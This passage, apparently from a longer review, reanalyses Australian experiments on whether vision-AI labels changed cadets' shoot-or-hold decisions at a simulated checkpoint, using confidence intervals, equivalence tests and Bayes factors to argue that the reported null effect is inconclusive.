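The AI group scored over six and a half points higher on the questions, and its probability judgements were closer to the experts'. The advantage was significant for four of the seven groups of questions, which mostly had short, factual answers, such as who controlled the town. It wasn't significant for the three groups that required longer arguments about unclear evidence. Despite scoring higher, the AI group felt no more confident than the other soldiers.

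The test included two trick questions, and the AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. For one, the soldiers had to say which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed, and the right answer was "none". Yet the AI group scored lower than the other group on only one of the 21 items in this part of the test, so it did better on at least one trick question even though the tool was wrong. Some soldiers may have checked the sources, but Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many repeated the tool's answer.

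This is fairly good evidence that an aid can improve analysts' work when they are short of time, but weaker evidence about a gunner. The soldiers had half an hour to read the texts, and much of their advantage probably came from finding the right article sooner. A gunner already has the figure on the screen. The sample was small, the three AI functions were tested together, and one of the four authors worked for the AI company Aleph Alpha.

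### Worse than the better of the two

Even if aided people beat unaided people, they may do worse than the software would have done without them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. They did particularly poorly in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

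Both averages can be true, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each figure is either armed or unarmed, an aid identifies 90 per cent of figures correctly, the gunner alone identifies 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent.

| | Share of figures |
|---|---|
| Both right | 72% |
| Only the aid right | 18% |
| Only the gunner right | 8% |
| Both wrong | 2% |

The gunner alone is right on 80 per cent of figures and the aid on 90 per cent, and they disagree on 26 per cent. The gunner is right in 8 of those 26 percentage points. Gunners using the aid therefore do better than they would alone if they settle more than 31 per cent of the disagreements correctly. To beat the aid, they have to settle more than 69 per cent correctly. Settling them at random would give 85 per cent accuracy overall, which is better than the gunner alone but worse than the aid. Settling them all correctly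 would give 98 per cent.

In Skitka's first experiment, adding a person to the monitor barely improved overall accuracy. Students using the monitor handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, and the monitor alone would have handled 88.

Supporters of vision aids can reply that a force can't always use whichever performs better alone, the person or the software. If a force requires a person to approve each attack, it can only choose between a person with the aid and a person without it, and on that comparison the meta-analysis favours the aid. The software also can't do the gunner's whole job. It may recognise rifles better than any gunner, but the gunner has to judge hostile intent too, which an accuracy score for rifles doesn't measure.

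The reply is sound as far as it goes, but supporters who make it have to give up another of their claims, that the gunner will catch the aid's mistakes. A gunner who settles only half the disagreements correctly still identifies figures more accurately with the aid than without it, but overrules more correct labels than incorrect ones. In the example, the gunner would reject 9 correct labels and only 4 incorrect ones in every 100 figures. The force would therefore have a much weaker safeguard than it thinks it has.

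The average gain over unaided people comes from tasks as different as spotting fake hotel reviews and naming birds, so the aid may not improve decisions at a checkpoint. The labels had no significant effect on the Australian cadets' decisions.

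## The case that operators set the aid aside: the Australian cadet experiments

Those who expect operators to defer to a vision aid and those who expect it to improve their judgement both assume that operators pay attention to it. This assumption matters because an aid can neither mislead nor help someone who gives its output no weight. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues question it in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They argue that researchers should find out when people take notice of a vision aid before predicting how it will affect their judgement, but they don't claim that operators always ignore such aids.

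A gunner can set an aid aside without being averse to algorithms. He may look at a figure, see a rifle and not need a label to confirm it. Ignoring the label does no harm if he has identified the object correctly, but someone may die if he is wrong and the label is right. An experiment testing this view therefore has to measure how accurate people's own judgement was, as well as whether the labels changed it.

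If operators do set the aid aside, its wrong labels will cause fewer wrongful shots than critics fear. But a force that buys a vision aid to protect civilians will also find that it does little to protect them.

### The 2023 pilot

The research group, based at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, began with a pilot that used real detection software. Molloy, Huybers and colleagues (2023) describe the plan for the pilot in a poster, *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*. Role players would act out battlefield scenes in front of a camera on a disabled remote weapon, software would annotate the picture, and an operator would decide whether to press a disabled firing button. The researchers also warn that painting a weapon an unusual colour can make vision software fail.

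The exercise took three days, according to *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023). The researchers recorded the scenes on the first day. Cadets judged them without software on the second day and with Athena AI, a commercial Australian product, on the third. Athena AI marks weapons and vehicles, as well as things a soldier must not attack, such as a red cross or a person with raised hands. Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken told McLaughlin that the group needed to learn how soldiers would respond when the software identified a gun that "might actually be a camera with a big lens".

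Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues later wrote that the pilot had suggested some influence of the labels on moral decisions, but they didn't give its size or direction. If the same cadets took part on both days, they had practised before they saw the labels, and practice alone could have changed their decisions. The pilot used a working detector, so the researchers also couldn't choose which objects it would get wrong. They recommended a more tightly controlled experiment and ran it the following year.

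### The design of the 2024 experiments

Eighty-one trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy volunteered. Fifty-four took part on 21 August 2024, and another 27 on 18 and 25 September. They came from the army, navy and air force, and most were in their third year. Sixty-eight had played shooting games on a computer, ten had operated a remote weapon, and four reported combat experience.

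The researchers filmed role players in two settings and added imitation Athena AI labels to some of the clips.

| | Camera series | Phone series |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A figure comes out of a cabin and approaches a soldier on foot | A figure enters the frame and walks past a soldier on foot |
| Object | Rifle or camera | Gun or phone |
| Appearance | Military or civilian clothing | Man or woman |
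| Label | Correct, incorrect or none | Correct, incorrect or none |

Each series has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions, which makes 24 clips. Every participant watched six from each series in random order. The researchers chose the clips by an orthogonal design so that, for example, correct labels didn't appear mostly with rifles. This let them estimate the effect of the label separately from that of the object.

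Participants received a briefing of about ten minutes that gave them the role of the gunner at the checkpoint and the same order to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They also saw the Red Card, a pocket card listing the Australian Army's conditions for opening fire. The researchers told them that labels could be correct, incorrect or absent.

Participants aimed a crosshair with the mouse and clicked to shoot, which ended the clip. If they didn't shoot, the clip ran for its full length, about 20 seconds. The figure produced an object in the last part of the clip. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot if the object was a rifle or gun, and not to shoot if it was a camera or phone. Carrying a weapon doesn't by itself establish hostile intent. Dobos and colleagues give the example of an armed figure who shows such intent by also taking aim at friendly forces.

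The researchers found that the labels made no difference in the August round. They suspected that the footage was so clear that participants could easily see what the figure was holding and had no reason to consult a label. For the September round, they darkened the clips and lowered their resolution, hoping that participants who were unsure about the object would use the labels.

The September participants were new to the experiment, so they could not remember the clips, but this made the two rounds harder to compare. Twelve of the 27 were second-year students, whereas the August group had none. A third had completed the university's military ethics course, compared with 57 per cent in August. Any difference in results between the rounds may therefore be due to the different participants as well as the picture.

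### How far the labels changed decisions

Participants decided correctly in 77.6 per cent of cases with clear footage and 69.4 per cent with blurred footage. The labels made little difference in either round.

| Correct decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these percentages to the camera series alone, which must be a mistake. The percentages average 77.6 and 69.4 per cent, which are the overall accuracy figures for both series combined. Accuracy in the camera series was only about 61 per cent with clear footage and 49 per cent with blurred footage.

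The percentages give a rough measure of reliance. Following a correct label always leads to the right decision, and following an incorrect one leads to the wrong decision, provided that incorrect labels turn weapons into harmless objects and the reverse. Since the clips were split about evenly between armed and unarmed figures, reliance is then simply the difference in accuracy:

reliance = accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with incorrect labels

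The gap is close to zero in both rounds, at 0.03 with clear footage and −0.03 with blurred footage. If the labels were spread evenly, that is about six decisions out of 216 for each kind of label with clear footage, and about three out of 108 in the opposite direction with blurred footage. By comparison, the students in Skitka's flight simulator followed about two thirds of the monitor's wrong instructions.

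The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a clip changes the chance of a correct decision. If p is that chance, the model for the camera series is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = intercept + object + clothing + label

The phone series has the figure's gender in place of clothing. The researchers fitted a separate model for each series in each round. A positive coefficient means the feature makes a correct decision more likely, and a coefficient of 0 means it makes no difference. The table gives the label coefficients, measured against the average of the three label conditions, with standard errors in brackets.

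| | Correct label | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Camera series, clear | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.21) |
| Camera series, blurred | 0.14 (0.30) | −0.55 (0.31) |
| Phone series, clear | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.15 (0.34) |
| Phone series, blurred | −0.27 (0.40) | 0.29 (0.43) |

None of these coefficients is statistically significant, although with so few participants a real effect could have gone undetected. The closest to significance is −0.55, for blurred clips in the camera series without a label. In the researchers' example of a figure in military clothing with a rifle, predicted accuracy is 87.3 per cent with an incorrect label and 69.6 per cent with no label.

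This pattern is odd because incorrect labels should have made participants less accurate than no label if they had deferred to the labels, and correct labels should have helped most if they had used them well. Perhaps any box draws attention to the object and makes people look harder, but with this many coefficients, one near-significant result could easily be due to chance.

Other features had clearer effects. The object was significant in three of the four models. The figure's gender was significant in both rounds of the phone series, where participants decided correctly more often about men than about women. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that most participants were men, which may have affected this result. They also report a small effect of clothing in the clear camera clips, though the coefficient is less than twice its standard error.

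### What the participants said about the labels

After each clip, participants said whether they felt they had made the right decision and how the labels had affected it. The "no effect" figures in the last three rows are 100 per cent minus the percentages for the other two answers.

| | Positive effect | Negative effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage, correct label | 29.1% | 19.1% | 51.8% |
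| Clear footage, incorrect label | 19.4% | 34.2% | 46.4% |
| Blurred footage, correct label | 37.7% | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| Blurred footage, incorrect label | 22.1% | 45.2% | 32.7% |

Participants reported that the labels had some effect, good or bad, in about half their answers on clear footage and nearly two thirds of those on blurred footage. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that people relied on the labels somewhat more when they couldn't see well, but the decisions don't support that. If participants had followed the labels more with blurred footage, the gap in accuracy between decisions made with correct and incorrect labels should have grown. Instead, participants made slightly more correct decisions with incorrect labels.

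Participants' answers are compatible with their decisions if the labels affected how they felt but rarely changed what they did. They may have found a label that contradicted them distracting or annoying, and reported this as a negative effect even though they stuck to their decision. Labels could also have pushed some people towards the right decision and others away from it, so the changes cancelled out. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know what each person would have done without the label.

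Even when the labels were correct, a fifth to a quarter of the answers about them reported a negative effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think the participants who answered this way had probably misjudged the scene, so a correct label seemed to contradict what they saw. If so, they blamed the software for some of their own errors.

Participants were confident in their decisions under all three label conditions. They were somewhat more confident when they were right, but still very confident when they were wrong. The second group, which saw blurred footage, was more confident than the group that saw clear footage, although it made more mistakes. It may have been more self-assured because more of its members had experience of similar scenarios.

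In their written comments, many participants said they stopped trusting the software after they noticed its first mistake, even when later labels were correct. They said they focused on cues they thought software would struggle to interpret, such as body language and movement. Some found the 20-second clips slow and felt no urgency. Many stressed that a human should keep control of critical decisions.

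More than half of the participants in each round rated the scenes as completely or mostly realistic, and the share was higher for blurred footage. Participants objected more to the repetition: the same actors reappeared in nearly identical scenes, and some participants could hardly tell one clip from another. Some also thought that a real enemy would behave less obviously. The soldiers participants were protecting didn't wear Australian or allied uniforms, which made it hard to tell who was on which side.

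### The figure with the camera

By far the largest effect in the experiments came from the object a figure carried, not from the labels. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' model predicts that 93.7 per cent of decisions will be correct when the figure wears military clothing, carries a rifle and appears in clear footage with an incorrect label. The prediction falls to 32.1 per cent when a camera replaces the rifle and nothing else changes.

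This drop comes from the coefficient for the object, −1.72. The log odds of a correct decision rise by 1.72 when the object is a rifle and fall by 1.72 when it is a camera. Switching from rifle to camera therefore lowers the log odds by 3.44, which divides the odds by about 31, from roughly 15 to 1 to about 1 to 2. With blurred footage, the same switch lowers predicted accuracy from 87.3 to 19.6 per cent.

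The correct decision was to hold fire on the figure with a camera, so an accuracy of 32 per cent means that about two thirds of participants shot someone who posed no threat. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40*, an online summary of the research, confirms that many participants shot this figure. The camera had a long lens, and the researchers tentatively concluded that participants had mistaken it for the rifle they saw in other clips. They had deliberately chosen an unusual camera because soldiers and software both encounter unfamiliar objects in war.

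The predictions above are for one version of the scene. Applying the published coefficients to every version and averaging the results over clothing or gender and the three label conditions gives the approximate share of participants who shot each kind of figure.

| Object in the figure's hands | Shot, clear footage | Shot, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | 93% | 81% |
| Camera | 70% | 85% |
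| Gun | 96% | 98% |
| Phone | 7% | 16% |

These shares imply an accuracy of 61 per cent in the clear camera series, the same as the researchers report, and 48 per cent in the blurred series, where they report 49 per cent.

Participants spared most people with phones, so they weren't willing to shoot everyone, but they struggled to tell cameras from rifles. Their signal detection sensitivity (d′) was about 3 for guns and phones in both rounds. For rifles and cameras, it was about 0.9 with clear footage and close to zero with blurred footage, where they shot people with cameras about as often as people with rifles.

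This also helps to explain why they felt so sure. A person who looks at a camera and simply sees a rifle has no doubts about it. In 2023 the researchers had worried that software might mislead a soldier by labelling a camera as a gun, but in 2024 many of the cadets mistook a camera for a gun without being misled by the software.

The finding complicates the argument that people set the labels aside because they could see for themselves. That may be true of the phone series, where participants decided correctly about 94 per cent of the time with clear footage and a label could add little. In the camera series, participants were wrong to think they could see for themselves. A label reading "camera" could have helped them a great deal, but it doesn't seem to have done so. The coefficients imply that about 65 per cent of participants still fired at a figure in military clothing when the footage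 was clear and the camera was correctly labelled.

That last figure is less secure than the others. The researchers don't report separate results for correctly and incorrectly labelled cameras, and they assume in their model that a correct label changes the log odds by the same amount for a camera as for a rifle. The label "camera" might have saved some people while the label "rifle" did nothing, and the model would have combined the two effects into one estimate. Still, if correct labels had prevented most of these shootings, they should have noticeably raised accuracy in the camera series, but with clear footage the coefficient for correct labels was 0.00.

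### Hesitation or over-firing

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer that participants hesitated to pull the trigger, and describe this as caution in the face of uncertainty. They report that, with clear footage, 96.1 per cent of decisions were correct when the right action was to hold fire, but only 68.9 per cent when it was to shoot. With blurred footage, the figures were 86.0 and 62.8 per cent.

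The figures don't fit that description. Each version with a rifle is matched by one with a camera, and each with a gun by one with a phone, so about half the clips called for fire. Overall accuracy should therefore be midway between 96.1 and 68.9 per cent, at 82.5 per cent, but the researchers report 77.6 per cent. For blurred footage, the same calculation gives 74.4 per cent, but they report 69.4 per cent.

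The totals do fit if the percentages describe the decisions that participants made. On this reading, 68.9 per cent of the shots were correct, and so were 96.1 per cent of the decisions to hold fire. The share of decisions that were shots follows from the overall accuracy:

68.9 × share of shots + 96.1 × (1 − share of shots) = 77.6

Participants therefore fired in about 68 per cent of clips, although only half called for it. With blurred footage they fired in just over 70 per cent. The caption to the researchers' graph supports this reading, because it describes the percentages as split by "participant decision". Multiplying 54 and 27 participants by 12 clips gives 648 and 324 decisions, which divide roughly as follows.

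| Decisions (inferred) | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Shot an armed figure | 304 | 145 |
| Shot an unarmed figure (wrongful shot) | 137 | 86 |
| Spared an unarmed figure | 199 | 80 |
| Spared an armed figure (missed threat) | 8 | 13 |

In this reconstruction, 48 to 49 per cent of the clips show armed figures, close to the half expected from the design. The regression coefficients give a slightly different split for clear footage, about 126 wrongful shots and 19 missed threats, but wrongful shots still far outnumber missed threats.

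The camera result is a further reason to doubt that participants were hesitant to shoot. They shot most of the people with cameras, who made up half of the unarmed figures, so they cannot have correctly held fire in 96.1 per cent of the clips with unarmed figures. Even if they had spared everyone with a phone, their accuracy on unarmed figures would have been only about 65 per cent. Nor do they seem to have been hesitant with armed figures, since they shot over 90 per cent of those with rifles and guns in the clear footage.

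This is an inference from published summaries. The researchers have the individual decisions, and a count of shots for each object would show which reading is right. The difference matters in practice because Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say that detection systems must account for the hesitancy they describe. A developer might respond by lowering the threshold at which the software displays the label "rifle", to encourage cautious gunners to fire. If participants were in fact firing too often, and any of them followed the labels, that change would encourage their most common mistake.

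## How much the Australian null result can show

The Australian cadets decided about as accurately with incorrect labels as with correct ones, and none of the reported label coefficients was statistically significant. A significance test can't show that the labels had no effect. It assumes that the effect is exactly zero and gives the chance, called the p-value, of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A higher p-value means only that the result would not be very surprising if the labels had no effect, and it might be just as unsurprising if they had a moderate one.

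*Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (Dienes, 2014) illustrates this with a simulated experiment that has a real effect and an even chance of detecting it. One run gave a p-value of 0.028 and the next gave 0.817, although the effect was the same both times. Someone who saw only the second run might have taken it as strong evidence that there was no effect.

Medical statisticians have warned against this reading for decades, as in Altman and Bland's *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). Their letter *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004) criticised the conclusion that adenoid surgery was ineffective against ear infections, because the trial's data were compatible with an 18-point reduction in the risk of further infections. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025)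 examined 599 articles from ten journals. It estimates that 76 to 85 per cent of articles discussing a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. Only 4 to 8 per cent explicitly raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it.

### The range of effects the percentages allow

A confidence interval shows what a p-value leaves out, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. A rough one for the labels needs only the published accuracy rates and the number of decisions, which was about 216 for each label condition with clear footage and 108 with blurred footage. If p₁ and p₂ are the accuracy rates in two conditions with n decisions each, the uncertainty in the difference between them is

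standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With clear footage, accuracy was 78.6 per cent with correct labels and 75.9 per cent with incorrect ones, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. The standard error is 4.0 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) runs from about −5 to +11 points. The table gives the same calculation for each pair of conditions.

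| Difference in accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label minus incorrect label | +2.7 (−5 to +11) | −2.8 (−15 to +9) |
| Correct label minus no label | +0.4 (−7 to +8) | +2.7 (−10 to +15) |
| Incorrect label minus no label | −2.3 (−10 to +6) | +5.5 (−7 to +18) |

These ranges are wide for decisions about whom to shoot. With clear footage, incorrect labels could have caused ten extra mistakes in every 100 decisions, which would support concerns about deference. Correct labels could have prevented eight, which supporters of vision aids would count as a success. The data are also compatible with the labels having no effect.

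The smallest true effect that a study would detect four times in five, called its minimum detectable effect, is about 2.8 standard errors. To be detected that often in this study, the gap between correct and incorrect labels would have to be about 11 points with clear footage and 17 with blurred footage.

If one cadet in 20 followed every label and the other 19 ignored them, the average gap would be 5 points. An army would want to know if one gunner in 20 fired at whatever the software called a rifle. Yet an experiment of this size would produce a statistically significant difference only about 24 per cent of the time with clear footage and 13 per cent with blurred footage.

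This simple calculation treats all the decisions as independent, although each cadet made 12 of them. The true intervals may be a little narrower, because each cadet saw clips under different label conditions and differences in general ability therefore largely cancel out. They would be wider if cadets differed a lot in how much they followed the labels. Checking this would require the data on individual decisions.

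The published models don't seem to settle it either. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe their regression as a repeated-measures analysis, which can account for several decisions coming from the same person. But their standard errors are almost identical to those from an ordinary logistic regression that treats all the decisions as independent.

### The same uncertainty in the regression

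The regression might have narrowed the range, because it accounts for the large effect of the object. The coefficient for incorrect labels isn't reported, but it must be minus the sum of the other two, because the coefficients are measured against the average of the three label conditions and so add up to zero. In the camera series with clear footage, that is −(0.00 + 0.14) = −0.14, which puts correct labels 0.14 above incorrect ones on the log-odds scale.

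Raising e to the power of 0.14 gives an odds ratio of 1.15 (1 would mean no difference), so the odds of a correct decision were 1.15 times as high with a correct label as with an incorrect one. If the conditions were balanced, the standard error of the 0.14 difference is √3 times that of a single coefficient, or about 0.36. The same steps give rough intervals for the other models.

| Correct against incorrect labels | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
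|---|---|---|
| Camera series, clear | 1.15 | 0.56 to 2.35 |
| Phone series, clear | 2.1 | 0.6 to 7 |
| Camera series, blurred | 0.76 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Phone series, blurred | 0.78 | 0.2 to 3.2 |

An odds ratio of 2.35 would be a large effect. For the figure in military clothing with a camera, the model predicts that 32 per cent of cadets hold fire under an incorrect label. With an odds ratio between 0.56 and 2.35, between 21 and 53 per cent would hold fire under a correct label. At the top of that range, a correct label instead of an incorrect one would stop about one in five cadets from shooting the person with the camera. The model uses the same label effect for rifles and cameras, so the true uncertainty about cameras is even larger.

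### Two problems in the published tables

The statement that labels were not significant in any model depends on how Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested significance, and their use of asterisks is puzzling. In the clear camera series, they mark the clothing coefficient (−0.27, standard error 0.15) as significant at the 5 per cent level, although it is 1.8 standard errors from zero and the usual two-sided test requires 1.96. In the blurred camera series, the coefficient for no label (−0.55, standard error 0.31) is also about 1.8 standard errors from zero, but it has no asterisk.

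One-sided tests, which count only results in one direction and require an estimate at least 1.645 standard errors from zero, would explain the asterisk for clothing and the second asterisk on the gender coefficient for blurred footage. But they would also put an asterisk on the coefficient for no label, and the headline finding would then need an exception.

That exception would mean little, because eight independent one-sided tests, each in whichever direction the estimate points, produce at least one false positive more often than not. It is better to test the three label conditions together, and for this model the published figures give a p-value of roughly 0.17. The more sensible correction is therefore to drop the asterisk for clothing and keep the conclusion about labels.

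The other problem is in the table that converts the coefficients into predicted accuracy. The model represents each label condition by a pair of codes.

| | Code for "correct" | Code for "no label" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1 | 0 |
| No label | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect label | −1 | −1 |

Changing an incorrect label to a correct one should therefore change both codes, from (−1, −1) to (1, 0). The published predictions can be reproduced only by changing the first code to 1 and leaving the second at −1, but the pair (1, −1) doesn't correspond to any condition in the experiment. Using the right codes with the published coefficients gives somewhat different predictions.

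| Predicted accuracy | Incorrect label | Correct label, published | Correct label, recalculated | No label, published | No label, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle, clear | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Rifle, blurred | 87.3% | 90.0% | 83.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| Gun, clear | 91.9% | 96.5% | 95.9% | 89.4% | 92.9% |
| Gun, blurred | 95.9% | 93.2% | 94.8% | 97.7% | 97.0% |

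The rifle rows are for a figure in military clothing. The gun rows are for a woman, although the starting case in the accompanying text is a man. For a man, the model would predict about 97 per cent with clear footage.

Most of the changes are small, but two reverse the direction of a difference. With blurred footage and a rifle, cadets do slightly better with a correct label than with an incorrect one in the published table, but slightly worse in the recalculated figures. With clear footage and a gun, having no label changes from slightly worse than an incorrect label to slightly better. Neither difference is significant, and the corrections don't change the coefficients or the predictions for rifles and cameras. But anyone who quotes the published label predictions as estimates of how much the aid helps or harms will sometimes get the sign wrong.

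### How an effect could have stayed hidden

Accuracy on rifles, guns and phones was already near its maximum with clear footage, so even a perfect aid could have raised it by only a few points. Incorrect labels could have lowered it much further. The experiments were therefore a fairer test of whether labels mislead people than of whether they help.

Cadets had much room to improve only on the figure with the camera, which appeared in about a quarter of the decisions. If correct labels led another 20 in every 100 cadets to spare that figure and changed nothing else, the aid would be very useful, but overall accuracy would rise by only 5 percentage points, less than half the minimum detectable effect with clear footage.

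A regression can test for such a pattern if it includes an interaction, an extra term that lets the effect of the label differ from one object to another. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues don't report one. It would be worth running on their data but probably wouldn't be conclusive, because each label condition contains only about 54 decisions about cameras with clear footage and 27 with blurred footage. With so few decisions, even a direct comparison would usually detect only effects of about 25 points or more.

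Opposite effects can also cancel out, as in the invented example of the 100 clips. If a box of any kind made the cadets pause and cut the share who shot by 5 points for every object, overall accuracy would stay the same. Firing rates for each label would show the change, but the published results don't include them.

Finally, splitting the data into four models left few decisions in each, 324 per series for clear footage and 162 for blurred footage. The researchers also do not report a test of whether the labels mattered more when the picture was poor, although they ran the September round to find that out. The raw gap fell by 5.5 points, from +2.7 to −2.8. The 95 per cent interval for that change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 9, so blurring the footage could have made the cadets rely on the labels much more, much less or about the same.

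### Could the effect be negligible?

Researchers used to interpret a null result by stating the effect size their study had a good chance of detecting and concluding that any true effect was probably smaller. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, no longer recommend this, because equivalence tests address the question directly. Calculating a study's power from the effect it found is no better, because, as Dienes points out, the answer depends entirely on the p-value and adds nothing to it.

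An equivalence test checks whether an effect is small enough to count as negligible, against a limit fixed beforehand. It starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the limit, rather than zero as in an ordinary test, and looks for evidence against that assumption. Because an effect could lie in either direction, the usual method uses two one-sided tests, one against the upper limit and one against the lower. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that passing both at the 5 per cent level is the same as having a 90 per cent confidence interval that lies entirely between the limits.

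A large study can provide good evidence that any effect is too small to matter. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (2024) treated half a letter grade in performance reviews as the smallest difference worth caring about. Each comparison included well over 1,000 employees, which was enough to reject a difference that large in either direction. This gave good grounds for saying that hybrid work had not damaged performance by that standard.

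The limit needs a reason. In a fictional back-pain trial, Harms and Lakens set it at 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale because earlier research found that patients start to feel slightly better at that point. Vision aids have no agreed figure. A limit of 5 points is defensible, since it corresponds to one gunner in 20 following every label, but someone who cares mainly about rare fatal errors might want a stricter one. The Australian researchers don't report a limit, so any test against one now comes after the results are known.

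| Equivalence test with a limit of 5 points | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct minus incorrect label, 90% interval | −3.9 to +9.3 | −13.0 to +7.4 |
| p-value against the lower limit, −5 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| p-value against the upper limit, +5 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Smallest limit the data would pass | 9.3 points | 13.0 points |

Neither round passes, because both p-values in a column must be below 0.05. With clear footage, the data rule out cadets being 5 or more points worse with correct labels than with incorrect ones, but hardly anyone expected that. They don't rule out cadets being 5 points better with correct labels, which is the direction reliance would produce.

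The experiments were too small to pass the test, whatever the result. The limits are 10 points apart, but the 90 per cent interval is about 13 points wide with clear footage and 20 with blurred footage, so it would have extended past both limits even if accuracy had been identical under both kinds of label. Pooling the rounds, which ignores the differences between them, gives a gap of 1.1 points and an interval from −4.5 to +6.6, which is still too wide.

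### Weighing no effect against some effect

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 4 in favour of no effect means the data are four times as likely if there is no effect as under the rival hypothesis. By a common convention, which Dienes traces to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence, and anything between 1/3 and 3 is weak. Unlike an equivalence test, the method doesn't require the researcher to set a smallest effect worth caring about, but it does require them to specify which effects the rival hypothesis predicts.

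If the rival hypothesis is that labels have a moderate effect in either direction, represented by a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is about 2.2 with clear footage and 1.8 with blurred footage, which is weak evidence. If the rival hypothesis allows only positive reliance, with small effects the most likely, the factors are 1.5 and 2.5. Pooling the two rounds raises the factor against the first rival hypothesis to about 3, the border of substantial evidence, but this assumes that both rounds measured the same thing, which is doubtful.

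If we assume that every degree of reliance from none to complete is equally likely, the data favour no effect by about 11 to 1 with clear footage and 18 to 1 with blurred footage, because most of that range lies far above the gaps the researchers found. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a theory that predicts heavy reliance, but hardly any evidence against one that predicts a little.

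Non-significant results are often inconclusive. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* (2016) reanalysed non-significant findings and found that only a fifth supported the hypothesis of no effect. Nearly two thirds did not distinguish between that hypothesis and the alternative.

### What the researchers can claim

The cadets, as a group, did not follow the labels strongly in these filmed scenes. The upper ends of the 95 per cent intervals are 11 points with clear footage and 9 with blurred footage. Even if the repeated decisions made the true standard errors twice as large, the upper ends would be only about 19 and 21 points, far below the reliance of Skitka's students on their monitor. This is substantial evidence against the view that people will defer to almost any automated aid. But the experiments can't distinguish cadets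 who ignored the labels completely from cadets who relied on them a little, and even slight reliance could matter a great deal once thousands of gunners use the software.

The researchers sometimes say something close to this. Dobos and colleagues say it would be "too hasty a conclusion" that such tools will have no observable effect in real battles, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call for further research to determine the effects conclusively. Both papers also restrict their findings to relatively simple scenes. These cautions are mostly about whether the result would hold elsewhere, but the intervals leave considerable doubt about the effect in the laboratory itself.

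Elsewhere, Dobos and colleagues use stronger language, writing that the labels had "no real impact" on decisions in their controlled settings and "negligible influence" on judgement. Those are claims of equivalence, and the data don't pass an equivalence test with any limit below 9 points. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) uses a very similar case to illustrate insufficient reporting: a researcher concludes from a p-value of 0.92 that memory load had no effect on reaction time. It recommends also stating the equivalence limit and the interval.

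Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also conclude that some of the ethical disquiet about vision aids is unwarranted "or is at least premature", and that some of the optimism may be unfounded. "Premature" is fair if it means that nobody has yet shown the harm in this setting. "Unwarranted" goes too far, because the clear-footage data don't rule out ten extra mistakes per 100 incorrect labels, which would justify a good deal of disquiet. They also say that their experiments did not support the suggestion from the pilot study that labels have some influence on moral decisions. That is true, but the experiments didn't refute the suggestion either, unless the influence in the pilot study was large.

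## Whether clear images, ample time and early errors explain the result

If the labels really did have little influence on the cadets, people may pay little attention to vision aids in general, or something about these experiments may have made the labels easy to ignore. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the footage was too clear, that the 20-second clips created no sense of urgency, and that participants lost trust once they noticed a wrong label. The briefing had also told participants that labels could be wrong. It matters which explanation is right because a gunner in the field may have a poor picture, two seconds to decide and an aid that seldom errs.

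How much a label should influence people depends on how sure they already are and how often the aid is right. The formula for weighing the advice of Holbrook's robot applies here too, if the aid mislabels rifles as cameras as often as it mislabels cameras as rifles. The table gives the chance that the object is a rifle after the gunner sees the label "camera".

| Gunner's estimate before the label | Aid right 50% of the time | Aid right 80% of the time | Aid right 99% of the time |
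|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 83% | 16% |

A gunner who is 95 per cent sure can reasonably overrule an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, but not one that is right 99 per cent of the time. A label that is right only half the time gives the gunner no useful information, even when the image is poor. The Australian labels were right about half the time. Any cadets who worked this out and ignored them were relying on the labels as much as their accuracy justified, so their decisions provide little evidence of how they would treat a better aid.

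### Clear and blurred images

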